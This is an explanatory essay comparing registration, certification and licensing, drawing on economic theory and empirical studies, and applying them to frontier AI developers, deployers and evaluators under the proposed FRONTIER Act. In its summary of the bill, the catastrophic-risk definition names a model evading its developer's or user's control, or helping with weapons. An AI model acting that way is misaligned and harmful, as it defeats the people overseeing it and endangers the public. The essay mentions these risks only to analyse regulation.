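# Registration, certification or licensing: which tier of regulation suits frontier AI models, their deployers and their evaluators

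## What separates registration, certification and licensing?

Governments regulate occupations by controlling who may do a kind of work, or who may do it under a particular title. Economists usually sort these rules into three tiers. Registration requires practitioners to put their names on an official list. Certification reserves a title for people who have passed a test, but lets others do the same work without the title. Licensing bars anyone from doing the work without first getting permission. The tiers differ in what they cost, what kinds of harm they can prevent, and how easily an established profession can use them to keep rivals out.

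Legislators who want to regulate artificial intelligence now face the same choice, especially for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Bills in the US Congress in 2026 propose a register of companies, licenses for the auditors who check those companies and, in one case, a license for the models themselves. But laws use the words "registration", "certification" and "licensing" loosely, so a rule's name does not reliably show which tier it belongs to.

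### Friedman's definitions

The usual definitions come from chapter IX of the economist Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman, who opposed most occupational licensing, used them in an argument about how much freedom each level of control takes away, but people who reject that argument can still use the definitions.

Registration, in Friedman's sense, requires people to enter their names in an official register if they engage in certain activities. The authority may charge a fee, but it must accept anyone willing to sign. His example is the taxi driver, who could easily rob a passenger picked up at night. If the city lists its drivers, gives each one a number and makes them display it in the cab, a victim need only remember the number. Under registration alone, nobody checks whether the driver is honest or drives well, though many cities now demand much more of taxi drivers.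 The list helps the police find the driver afterward, and a driver who knows this may behave better. Friedman saw a similar use in registering shops that sell firearms.

Certification adds a judgment about quality. An agency attests that a person has certain skills, but it cannot stop people without the certificate from selling the same skills. Friedman wrote that in most US states anybody could be an accountant, but only people who had passed a particular test could put "CPA" (certified public accountant) after their names or on their signs. Some states similarly reserved the word "architect" for people with a certificate, though others could still charge for advice on how to build a house. Certification can also be private. Friedman's examples include the Good Housekeeping seal, industrial testing laboratories, universities that vouch for their graduates, and department stores that vouch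 for what they sell.

Under licensing, no one may practice without permission from a recognized authority. Applicants must demonstrate competence or pass tests meant to ensure it, and anyone who practices without a license risks a fine or jail. Friedman's main example is the physician. He thought certification could satisfy almost every argument that people outside a profession make for licensing it. Whether that is true depends heavily on who is harmed when the work goes wrong.

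The definition of licensing does not depend on the quality of the test. Friedman quotes the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn on a 1952 Texas statute that required every applicant for a pharmacist's license to swear that they were not a Communist. The oath had little to do with dispensing medicines, but it was still a condition of a license because no one could lawfully work as a pharmacist in Texas without swearing it.

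### A test for classifying rules

Registration, certification and licensing differ in what a person without the credential may do. Under registration, an unlisted person only has to sign up to practice. Under certification, people without the credential may do all the work but may not use the title. Under licensing, they may not practice.

Registration and licensing can look alike, since an unregistered taxi driver breaks the law just as an unlicensed physician does. But the driver can comply by filling in a form and paying a fee, whereas the physician needs someone else's approval. If a statute forbids an activity without a particular document, but no clause lets an official refuse to issue it, the rule is registration, even if it is strictly worded.

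Many familiar regulatory names don't match the tier they suggest. A "registered nurse" in the United States has passed an examination and holds a state license. Pesticide makers must "register" each product with the Environmental Protection Agency, but this registration is a product license, because the agency reviews data first and can refuse, and with narrow exceptions nobody may sell an unregistered pesticide. The "certificates" that the Federal Aviation Administration issues to pilots, airlines and aircraft designs are also licenses, since ordinary commercial flight is illegal without them.

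Some rules belong to two tiers at once. Friedman noticed that many states were reserving a growing range of activities to certified public accountants. The certificate had become a license for those activities, though it was still only a title for other accounting work. A register can also be partly a license. If its keeper can suspend entries, anyone can register, but staying on the list depends on an official's judgment. How much the register resembles a license depends on the grounds for suspension. A registrant suspended for an unpaid fee can fix the problem without anyone's permission, but suspending one for unsafe conduct is a licensing decision made after the work has begun.

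Private approval can also gain the force of a license without the approval itself changing. A council of the American Medical Association, the main association of US physicians, kept a list of approved medical schools. By itself, the list was a private certificate. But almost every state required physicians to have graduated from a school on its official list, and almost every state's list was identical to the council's. In those states, students at a school that lost the council's approval could therefore no longer qualify for a license. A private safety certificate for AI models would have the same force if a statute required it for release.

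### From people to models

Friedman's definitions concern people who do a job, but in AI a government can attach permission to a company, a model, a particular use of a model, or the people who check the model. The actors that matter most are developers, deployers and evaluators. A developer is the company that trains a model. A deployer is an organization that uses the model in its own service or work, such as a hospital summarizing patient records or a bank screening loan applications. An evaluator is an outside body that tests the model or audits its developer. A single law can register developers, license evaluators and require nothing of deployers, so anyone asking whether AI should need a license has to specify who or what would be licensed.

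Regulators can also choose whether to license an AI developer as a firm, approve its individual products, or do both, as in aviation. An airline obtains its certificate by satisfying the authorities about its staff, maintenance and procedures, and then runs flights without seeking permission for each one. Aircraft designs need their own certificates, and even an excellent airline may not carry passengers in an uncertified design. Under a firm license for AI, an authority would examine a developer's security, staff and safety procedures and then let it release models on its own judgment. Under product approval, every model would have to pass an assessment before release, whoever trained it. Neither approach can replace the other, because a careful company can train a model with dangerous abilities that it did not foresee, and thieves can copy a model that passes every test if its developer's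 security is poor.

Product approval also poses a problem that licensing people mostly avoids, because an approved model can change much faster than a licensed physician. After approval, a developer can retrain the model, connect it to new tools, or let customers fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes). If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, outsiders can alter copies that the developer no longer controls. Any approval scheme therefore needs a rule for when a changed model counts as a new one.

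The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the oversight of frontier developers, attempts such a rule, although it uses the rule to trigger disclosure rather than approval. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are a new fine-tuning capability, the release of a model weight and an added feature. The definition is nearly circular, because it uses the need for a new assessment to identify which changes need one. The drafters evidently saw that more was needed, since the bill gives a regulator 180 days after enactment to write detailed criteria.

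A firm license largely avoids the problem because it covers whatever the company does next, but it gives regulators less control over any one model. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has a more basic doubt about product approval. He argues that the model may in future stop being the right layer to regulate at all, because controls on a model don't cover what customers later build from it or how it behaves once deployed.

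### The FRONTIER Act as a mixed case

The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) mixes the tiers more clearly than most proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925. The July version would require large developers to register and some evaluators to be licensed, but it would not require licenses for models.

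The bill addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. It might provide help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. Biased loan decisions and bad medical advice to a single patient fall outside the definition.

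The bill sorts developers into classes by size, and each class carries its own duties as well as those of the classes below it. The announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes these as "tiered requirements", but the tiers are classes of company, not Friedman's levels of control.

| Size class | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
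|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents, generally within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk; hire an outside auditor every year; register |
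| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over the past 36 months | Retain a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. This is a registration requirement, though it is worded like a licensing one, because the developer can always satisfy it by its own actions. The bill lists no ground on which the regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could reject a truthful and complete statement.

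The checks on large and very large developers are harder to classify. A large developer's annual auditor checks only whether the company has followed its own published framework. The licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organization (IVO), judges whether a very large developer's framework and practices are good enough. King compares this to the difference between glancing at an essay to see that it answers the question and working out whether its argument is sound. He describes the large developers as "certified" for compliance. That doesn't quite match Friedman's use of the term, because certification in his sense is voluntary and these developers cannot decline the audit.

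For the developer, the IVO's assessment is a compulsory inspection rather than a license, and Friedman's scheme has no separate place for this kind of rule. A very large developer that refuses to retain an IVO, or withholds records from it, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation and each day. If the IVO reports that the safeguards are inadequate, the developer has fourteen days to set out in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections, but the report does not by itself prohibit the release of a model. The Secretary of Commerce can halt a model by issuing a suspension order on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, this would be the only federal power to restrict a frontier model on that ground.

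Among evaluators, IVOs need a license from the Under Secretary. Annual compliance auditors need only show competence, and neither they nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. An unlicensed firm that meets those conditions could therefore carry out the annual audit, but it would break the licensing rule if it performed an IVO's checks.

The bill hardly covers deployers. It often uses the verb "deploy", but to mean making a frontier model available to third parties, which developers do. A hospital that buys access to a model and uses it on its wards has no duties under the bill as a deployer. The Office of Rep. Trahan notes that the bill preserves states' power to regulate deployers and users.

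The size classes also have gaps. King points out that a developer counts as "very large" only if it passes both the revenue and the spending threshold, so a research venture could spend well over $10 billion and stay out of the class because it has no revenue yet. The class below has the same double condition, so a venture without revenue would not have to register either. King would let either threshold suffice. He also objects that the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although better algorithms may let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation. This restriction is inconsistent with the bill's instruction to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the threshold, since such advances are a reason to lower it.

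House leaders sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *US HB9925* (2026), showed no further action by early September. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on December 4 that Obernolte was still in talks with her but had not formally signed on to the new version. The revision keeps the IVOs and the government's power to block dangerous models. It does not override stronger state laws, whereas the July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk.

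The FRONTIER Act also competes with other bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which is product licensing in the full sense. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of these bills, with no binding federal safety standards. As of early December, Congress had enacted none of them.

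## What problem can each tier solve?

The case for regulating a market usually begins with a problem that buyers and sellers can't solve themselves. Two such problems matter most in choosing a tier. Buyers may be unable to tell good sellers from bad ones, or a sale may hurt people who had no part in it. Certification can deal with the first problem. The second may call for a license, though registration may be enough if the courts can make sellers pay for the damage.

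### Hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars to explain the first problem. The seller of a used car knows whether it runs well and the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which reflects the average car's quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. This lowers the average quality and then the price, until the owners of middling cars drop out too.

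In Akerlof's numerical version, the quality of cars runs evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, while buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so nobody buys. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

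Akerlof named several institutions that reduce the problem, including guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains, diplomas and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers. He did not determine which works best.

In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland treated a license as a minimum quality standard that removes the worst sellers. This raises average quality, so buyers will pay more, and the higher price draws in capable people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Leland found that a minimum standard raises welfare in a number of cases, though it is not generally the best possible remedy. According to a walk-through of his equations on the blog Healthcare Economist, it helps most where buyers care a lot about quality, demand falls little when the price rises, and quality is cheap to produce. Medicine probably meets the first two conditions but not the third. Leland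 also concluded that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high.

His result depends on better sellers having better opportunities elsewhere. Michael Metzger, who reworked the model in a paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that hidden quality is a general problem but found that a minimum standard may or may not help. If better sellers instead give up less than worse ones by entering the trade, licensing is no longer always desirable, so hidden quality alone does not justify a license.

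Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, looked at training, which many licenses require years of, instead of a fixed level of ability. Svorny (1997), in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, uses physicians to explain that training makes good work easier, so trained physicians do it more often, even when patients can't check. Shapiro found that licensing may raise total surplus if clients can't observe how much training a seller has had. If they can, licensing leaves some people worse off and nobody better off. Licensing and certification both tend to help buyers who value quality highly and hurt those who would settle for less.

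### Friedman's argument for certification

Friedman argued in 1962 that hidden quality justifies certification at most. He reasoned that a certificate supplies the information ordinary people need to judge a physician or a plumber, and their lack of it is the usual case for licensing. In his view, people who knowingly hire an uncertified practitioner have made their own choice and can't complain that nobody told them, and licensing only adds a ban on that choice.

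Friedman's next premise was that the ban is costly because it removes a limit on prices. Under certification, customers can go to uncertified practitioners if certified ones charge too much or admit too few newcomers. He also expected practitioners to end up in control of the rules, because they care about the rules far more than any customer does. Rottenberg (1962), in *The Economics of Occupational Licensing*, observed that requests for new licensing laws almost always came from practitioners. In a single session of the New Jersey legislature, florists, photographers and master painters were among those who asked for their own trades to be licensed.

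This argument depends on the customer bearing the consequences of a bad choice. Friedman recognized that this isn't always true. An incompetent physician may start an epidemic among people who never chose that physician, and then everyone, perhaps even the physician and the patient, might agree to restrict practice to competent people. Friedman still thought that the state had to weigh this benefit against the drawbacks, and he wrote that he found it difficult to see any case for licensing over certification. His own premises don't support going that far, because a patient can learn about the physician from a certificate and still decide to take the risk, which leaves the neighbors unprotected.

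Harm to outsiders isn't a conclusive reason for licensing either. Svorny points out that if licensing makes electricians expensive, more people will do their own wiring, and their neighbors may face more fires.

Later economists also found problems with certification. Shapiro showed that sellers may train too much to impress buyers, and that this can make certification worse than licensing or no rule at all. Berk and van Binsbergen (2019), in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, studied professions in which skill is scarce and higher pay does not create more of it. Buyers already pay less because they might get a charlatan. If a certificate exposes the charlatans, the price rises to match the better odds, which by itself leaves buyers no worse off. But fewer sellers are now competing, so the price rises further and buyers lose. Total welfare still rises, because skilled sellers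 gain more than buyers lose. A licensing standard lowers even total welfare, because it shuts out some skilled people by mistake. These results depend on the supply of skill being fixed, whereas in Leland's model a higher price brings in better sellers.

### A worked example

An invented market shows how harm to outsiders changes the ranking of the tiers. Half the sellers offer a good product, which costs 80 to make and is worth 100 to a buyer. The other half offer a bad product, which costs 30 to make and is worth 40. Each seller has one unit, and there are plenty of buyers. A test that costs 5 tells the two products apart without error. Surplus is the product's value to the buyer minus the costs of production and testing, averaged over all sellers, including those who sell nothing.

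With no rule, buyers who can't tell the sellers apart will pay at most 70, the average of 100 and 40. Good sellers can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave. Bad sellers keep trading with a surplus of 10 each, so the average surplus across all sellers, including those who left, is 5.

Under certification, good sellers take the test and can charge up to 100. Their surplus is 15 after the fee. Bad sellers still sell for up to 40, to buyers who know what they are getting, and average surplus rises to 12.5. Licensing also brings the good sellers back, but it bans a cheap product that was worth more to its buyers than it cost to make, so average surplus is 7.5. Licensing is better than no rule, as it can be in Leland's model, but certification is better than both, as Friedman argued.

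If each bad sale also does 80 of damage to outsiders, a bad sale that used to add 10 now subtracts 70. The average with no rule falls to −35. With certification it is −27.5, which is little better, because buyers of the bad product don't suffer the damage and have no reason to stop buying. With licensing it is still 7.5.

Registration can do better than that if sellers are liable for the damage and able to pay. The register tells victims whom to sue. A bad seller then faces total costs of 110, more than anyone will pay for the product, and leaves the market. Buyers can trust everyone who stays, so good sellers don't need the test, and the average is 10. But suppose that bad sellers can pay only 5 of the damage. Their costs rise to 35, which is still less than the 40 they can charge, so they stay. The good sellers leave, as they did with no rule, and the average is back at −35. (The 5 in damages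 makes no difference to the total, because it only moves money from seller to victim.)

| Rule | Average surplus if only buyers bear the consequences | Average surplus if each bad sale costs outsiders 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | −35 |
| Registration, sellers can pay all damages | 5 | 10 |
| Registration, sellers can pay only 5 | 5 | −35 |
| Certification | 12.5 | −27.5 |
| Licensing | 7.5 | 7.5 |

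Registration and certification can also work together. With registration alone, a bad seller who passes for a good one might charge as much as 100, so only damages above 70 are sure to keep bad sellers out. Adding a certificate means buyers will pay an uncertified seller no more than 40, so damages of just over 10 are enough. Bad sellers then leave and good ones take the test, for an average of 7.5. This matches the result of licensing, but nobody is banned.

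The best tier depends on who bears the harm, how much of it the seller can pay for, and how well a test separates good sellers from bad.

### Liability or rules in advance

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules that apply beforehand. It identifies four considerations: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the private party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

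Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts most of this into a formula. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if one happens. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

x + p(x)h.

But a company with assets y, which victims would sue with probability q, minimizes

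x + p(x) · q · min(h, y).

A company deterred only by the threat of lawsuits ignores any harm beyond the value of its assets and discounts the rest by its chance of avoiding a suit. Suppose, for illustration, that a company could do $100 billion of harm, has $20 billion in assets, and expects a 50% chance of being sued. It will take only as much care as would be right for a harm of $10 billion.

In these terms, a register raises q by helping victims find the company responsible, but it cannot raise y. A license requires a company to meet a standard before it may operate, however little the company owns. But the authority in Shavell's model can't see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. As a result, safe companies spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little.

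Shavell found that combining regulation with liability is often best. The authority can set a lower standard than it would need on its own, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies above it. If companies' assets or their chance of being sued are low enough, though, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on the standard. Running costs count against regulation. Shavell (2012) notes in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not any harm has occurred.

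Lawyers call a party that can't pay its damages in full "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may spend too little on making it safe. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing and so has a stronger reason to be careful. A company with few enough assets will still neglect safety.

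Voluntary insurance is unlikely to fill the gap, because companies that can't pay for the damage they cause have little reason to buy it. Someone with $30,000 who might do $100,000 of damage would spend seven-tenths of the premium insuring against losses they would never have to bear. If the state made insurance compulsory, an insurer could keep a company out of business by refusing to cover it, much as a licensing board can by refusing a license. Being insured would also give the company less reason to take care if the insurer couldn't see what precautions it took.

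Svorny makes a related argument for licensing. People can escape a fine by hiding assets or going bankrupt, but a physician who loses a license also loses years of future earnings. This argument is probably weaker for companies, because shareholders already lose a company's expected profits when it fails, whereas a physician keeps most of their future earnings after bankruptcy. Still, an authority can withdraw a license for unsafe conduct before anyone is harmed, while a suit for damages is possible only afterward.

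### Applying the conditions to frontier models

Much of what customers want to know about an AI model is how well it does ordinary tasks, such as writing working code or summarizing a contract accurately, which is hard to judge in advance. Friedman's argument for certification applies here, because a customer who chooses badly bears most of the harm. But the catastrophic risks that the FRONTIER Act addresses can fall on people who never used the model, such as the victims of a biological weapon it helped to make. Better information for customers wouldn't protect these victims. It could even do harm, because a warning that a model gives unusually good help with weapons would attract people who want to build them.

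Whether a developer could pay depends on the size of the disaster. A developer with several billion dollars in annual revenue might be able to pay for damage near the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, but no company could pay for a severe pandemic. Victims might also struggle to prove which model an attacker had used, especially if its weights were free to download. In Shavell's terms, that also lowers q. For the largest harms, registration and lawsuits would therefore leave developers with much too little reason to be careful.

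On this reasoning, a developer with few assets needs advance regulation more than a rich one does, if their models are equally dangerous. The FRONTIER Act instead puts the heaviest duties on the companies with the most revenue and spending. This makes sense to the extent that the biggest spenders train the most dangerous models, but it is weak where a poorer company can train equally dangerous ones.

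Knowledge of the risk is more evenly divided than in the textbook cases. A developer knows its own training methods and safeguards far better than an official does, which favors liability. But the government may know things the developer doesn't, such as which steps in making a weapon still stop would-be attackers. Shavell's 1983 paper allows for this with a second component of harm that only the regulator can observe. Where companies underestimate that component, liability leads them to take even less care, which strengthens the case for a standard.

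The market for frontier models also differs from Akerlof's, where sellers know what they are selling, because a developer may not know whether its model is dangerous. Both the developer and the buyer then have to rely on the test to find out, and tests of frontier models are far from perfect, unlike the one in the worked example.

Suppose instead that one bad seller in five passes the test, along with every good seller, and that nobody may take it twice. Five-sixths of those who pass are good, so buyers will pay them up to 90. At that price, even a seller who knows that its product is bad will risk the test fee of 5. With the damage to outsiders still at 80, licensing now gives an average of −2. Good sellers still contribute 7.5, but bad sellers' test fees subtract 2.5 and the sales of those who pass subtract another 7. Certification falls to −30. Licensing is still much better than certification,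 but slightly worse than banning the trade, which would give zero. Licensing does worse than a ban whenever more than one bad seller in seven passes.

The greater the harm, the better the test has to be. If each bad sale did 800 of damage and every bad seller took the test, licensing would be better than a ban only if fewer than one in 79 of those sellers passed. Sellers who knew their product was bad wouldn't pay 5 for such a small chance of passing, but those who didn't know would, and many AI developers may be in that position.

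A stricter test will also turn away some good sellers. In the example, this matters less than letting in bad ones, because turning away a good seller gives up a surplus of 20 while letting in a bad one loses 70. Nobody has comparable figures for frontier models. A model that speeds up medical research also benefits people who never bought it, and the example leaves out such benefits.

Besides testing the model, a licensing authority can impose conditions it can check directly, such as strong security for the weights or a limited first release. These conditions can reduce the damage even when a dangerous model passes the test. In the example with the imperfect test, conditions that halved the damage from each bad sale would raise the average under licensing from −2 to 2, if they cost nothing to meet.

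## What has licensing done to quality, entry and prices?

In theory, licensing can improve a market or damage it, so judging its effects requires evidence from places that have tried it. Higher prices alone don't show which happened, because customers pay more both when a license improves the work and when it only keeps rivals out. Researchers therefore also look at how much customers buy, how they rate the work, or their death rates.

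### Wages and employment across US states

US states differ in which occupations they license. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, but Wisconsin doesn't. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, used these differences to estimate the effects of licensing. Their data came from a monthly government survey that asked about 625,000 workers in 483 occupations, between 2015 and 2018, whether they held a license. They calculated the share of licensed workers in each occupation in each state, then compared each occupation with the same one in other states and with other occupations in the same state. This removes the effects of anything common to a whole state or a whole occupation, such as generally high wages in California.

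Kleiner and Soltas found that moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raised hourly wages by about 15% and weekly hours by 3%, and cut employment by about 25%. The employment figure is converted from a coefficient of −0.29 in a logarithmic equation, and it is the least stable of the three. When they compared only similar occupations within a state, the fall shrank to about 8%, which could be due to chance.

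Licensing also delayed workers' entry into an occupation by about 1.1 years, though it added only 0.4 years of formal schooling. The number of workers aged 25 or under fell by 48%. Licensing mostly deterred members of groups that change occupation often, who have less time to earn back the cost of training. Employment fell by about half in the most mobile quarter of the workforce but hardly changed in the least mobile half.

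Blair and Chung (2018), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared workers on either side of state borders and similarly found that licensing reduced the supply of labor by 17% to 27% on average. The effect was smaller for Black workers than for white workers.

### Inferring quality from demand

The survey that Kleiner and Soltas used has no information on how well anyone did the work, so they inferred quality from what buyers did. Suppose the price of an electrician rises by 15% and the work is no better. Customers will hire electricians less, and if they are sensitive enough to price, they will also spend less on them in total. If the work has improved by enough to justify the higher price, total spending will hold up or even grow. A change in spending therefore shows whether the price has risen by more than the quality has:

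change in quality-adjusted price = −(change in spending) ÷ (ε − 1)

Here ε is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Kleiner and Soltas set it at 3 in their main calculation. Their estimates imply that licensing cut spending on an occupation by about 6%, so the quality-adjusted price rose by about 3%. As the actual price rose by about 15%, buyers must have valued the improvement at about 12%, or 80% of the increase. (This calculation uses a fall in employment of about 24% instead of 29%.)

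The 80% figure depends heavily on ε, which Kleiner and Soltas took from earlier research because they couldn't determine it from their own data. Better quality offsets 23% of the price increase if ε is 1.5 and 92% if ε is 6.

In the main calculation, buyers' loss is too small to distinguish from zero. Workers lose more, because higher wages cover only about 60% of the cost of the required training. The total loss is 12% of the occupation's surplus, the value society would lose if nobody could do the work. Workers bear about 70% of that loss. Established practitioners may still favor a new license, because the law often exempts them from the training that later entrants must pay for.

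This method assumes that buyers judge quality correctly and that nobody else is affected. Kleiner and Soltas acknowledged that the second assumption fails for some work, such as construction, where a mistake can injure a passerby. They calculated that each year of required training would have to benefit outsiders by about 8.6% of the price to reverse their conclusion, while buyers valued a year of training at about 6%. Kleiner and Soltas thought so large a benefit to outsiders was implausible in the occupations they studied, but knew of no direct evidence on it.

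Kleiner and Soltas's result also doesn't cover occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine and law, because there are no unlicensed states to compare. Buyers seemed to value a license more in occupations that more states license. Extending that pattern, Kleiner and Soltas estimated that a license raises willingness to pay by about 50% in universally licensed occupations, enough to make licensing worthwhile there, and not at all in occupations that no state licenses. These figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that the 12% loss doesn't apply to all licensing.

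### Ratings on a home-services platform

Customer ratings give a more direct measure of quality. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than a million requests for jobs such as painting and home renovation on a large US platform. A customer describes the job and a few professionals send quotes. The customer can see each bidder's price and reviews, along with a badge if the platform has verified the bidder's license.

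The platform usually takes several days to verify a license, and customers see the badge only after it finishes. The professional is licensed throughout, so the delay isolates the effect of showing the badge. Farronato and colleagues found that customers were no more likely to hire a professional after the badge appeared, but were noticeably more likely to hire one who had just received a first review. In a separate survey of people who had bought home improvement services in the past year, fewer than 1% put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing a professional.

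Customers may ignore the badge because they assume that everyone has a license, so Farronato and colleagues also compared states with stricter and looser requirements, scoring each state's rules for each occupation on education, training and other conditions. A one-standard-deviation increase in strictness was associated with 2.2% fewer quotes per job and 3.2% higher prices. For jobs likely to cost more than $1,000, prices were over 20% higher.

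Among about 122,000 jobs that led to a hire, customers in places with stricter licensing rules were no more likely to leave a five-star review or use the platform again. The estimate for reviews is fairly precise, ruling out a gain of more than about one percentage point in the share of hires that earned five stars, which averaged 48%. The published version, by Farronato and colleagues (2024), reaches the same conclusion and adds some evidence that customers treat reviews and licenses as substitutes.

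But reviews can miss the dangers that licensing is supposed to prevent. Farronato and colleagues give the example of a roofer who ignores basic safety measures. The customer may not find out until long after writing the review, and a neighbor injured by the roof wouldn't write one. Rare faults would also be hard to detect in a sample of this size. Suppose one job in 10,000 leaves a dangerous fault and stricter licensing would halve that rate. Across 122,000 jobs, the number of faults would fall from about twelve to six, which would make no visible difference to average ratings even if every victim complained.

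### Midwives and maternal deaths

Farronato and colleagues compared stricter licensing with looser licensing, so their results don't show what happens when a government first licenses an occupation. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied such a change in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 US states introduced licenses for midwives, who had been almost unregulated. Early in that period, most women gave birth at home with a single attendant, either a doctor or a midwife, so the attendant's work directly affected whether the mother lived.

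About 650 mothers died for every 100,000 live births in the period. The leading cause was puerperal fever, an infection that attendants could carry between patients on their hands and clothes. Anderson and colleagues compared the change in maternal deaths in states that introduced a license with the change in other states over the same years, allowing for differences in population, the number of physicians, other health laws, and water and milk quality. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%.

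The timing supports a causal reading, because deaths had not begun to fall faster in these states before the laws took effect. General improvements in hygiene are an unlikely explanation, since deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth didn't fall with licensing. The estimate from city records, which include nine cities that adopted licensing before their states did, is a 6.7% reduction, but it is less certain.

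The effect on midwives' own patients was probably larger, because midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War. If that share stayed the same and the laws affected only midwives' patients, deaths among those patients fell by about 18%.

Even easy requirements seem to have helped. In eight of the 18 states with records from before and after the law, applicants could get a license after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness, intelligence and willingness to call a doctor in difficult cases, with no examination. Deaths fell by about 5% under these rules. They seemed to fall further where midwives had to graduate from a recognized school, but that difference could be due to chance. The effect was clearer in cities, where by many accounts officials enforced the laws more strictly.

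Mothers could hardly have noticed this improvement themselves. A licensed midwife in the South attended four or five births a year, so at the average death rate she would lose a mother about once in 30 to 40 years. Her clients' reviews would have shown almost nothing about her safety. The effect became visible only because governments counted deaths across whole states for decades.

Anderson and colleagues found no sign that the licensing laws reduced the number of professional midwives, though the census didn't reliably count the relatives and neighbors who also helped at births. They can't separate the effect of training from the effect of banning the untrained, because the laws introduced both at once.

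The politics of these laws were not especially public-spirited, but a rule that suits an established profession can still save lives. Doctors competed with midwives and blamed them for puerperal fever, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies at the time found that mothers died more often when doctors cared for them than when trained midwives did.

A modern license for midwives gave families more choice, whereas licensing reduced choice in most of the other studies. Kiser studied US births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20% to 30% when states began licensing midwives who aren't nurses. She found little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or infants.

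### Nurses, teachers and other professions

Most research on licensing and quality looks at changes to existing rules. In health care, many of these are scope-of-practice rules, which determine what a license holder may do. They particularly affect nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can do some of a physician's work. Anderson and colleagues describe a 2016 study of states that barred nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs. The ban raised the price of routine checkups for children and had no detectable effect on infant deaths. A 2017 study found that requiring physicians to supervise nurse-midwives made cesarean sections more likely and didn't improve birth weight or prevent injuries to babies.

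Farronato and colleagues cite two further studies in which giving nurses more independence from physicians improved the quality of service. Both measured quality as patients' access to care, which favors looser rules because a patient who sees a nurse sooner has better access even if the treatment is no better.

Some evidence favors licensing teachers. Farronato and colleagues report that a 2015 study by Bradley Larsen, one of their co-authors, found that stricter rules were associated with better quality, but mainly in high-income areas. Wealthier districts may find it easier to recruit from a smaller pool of qualified teachers. In a 2011 study that Anderson and colleagues summarize, child care regulation was associated with fewer centers but better care in those that remained.

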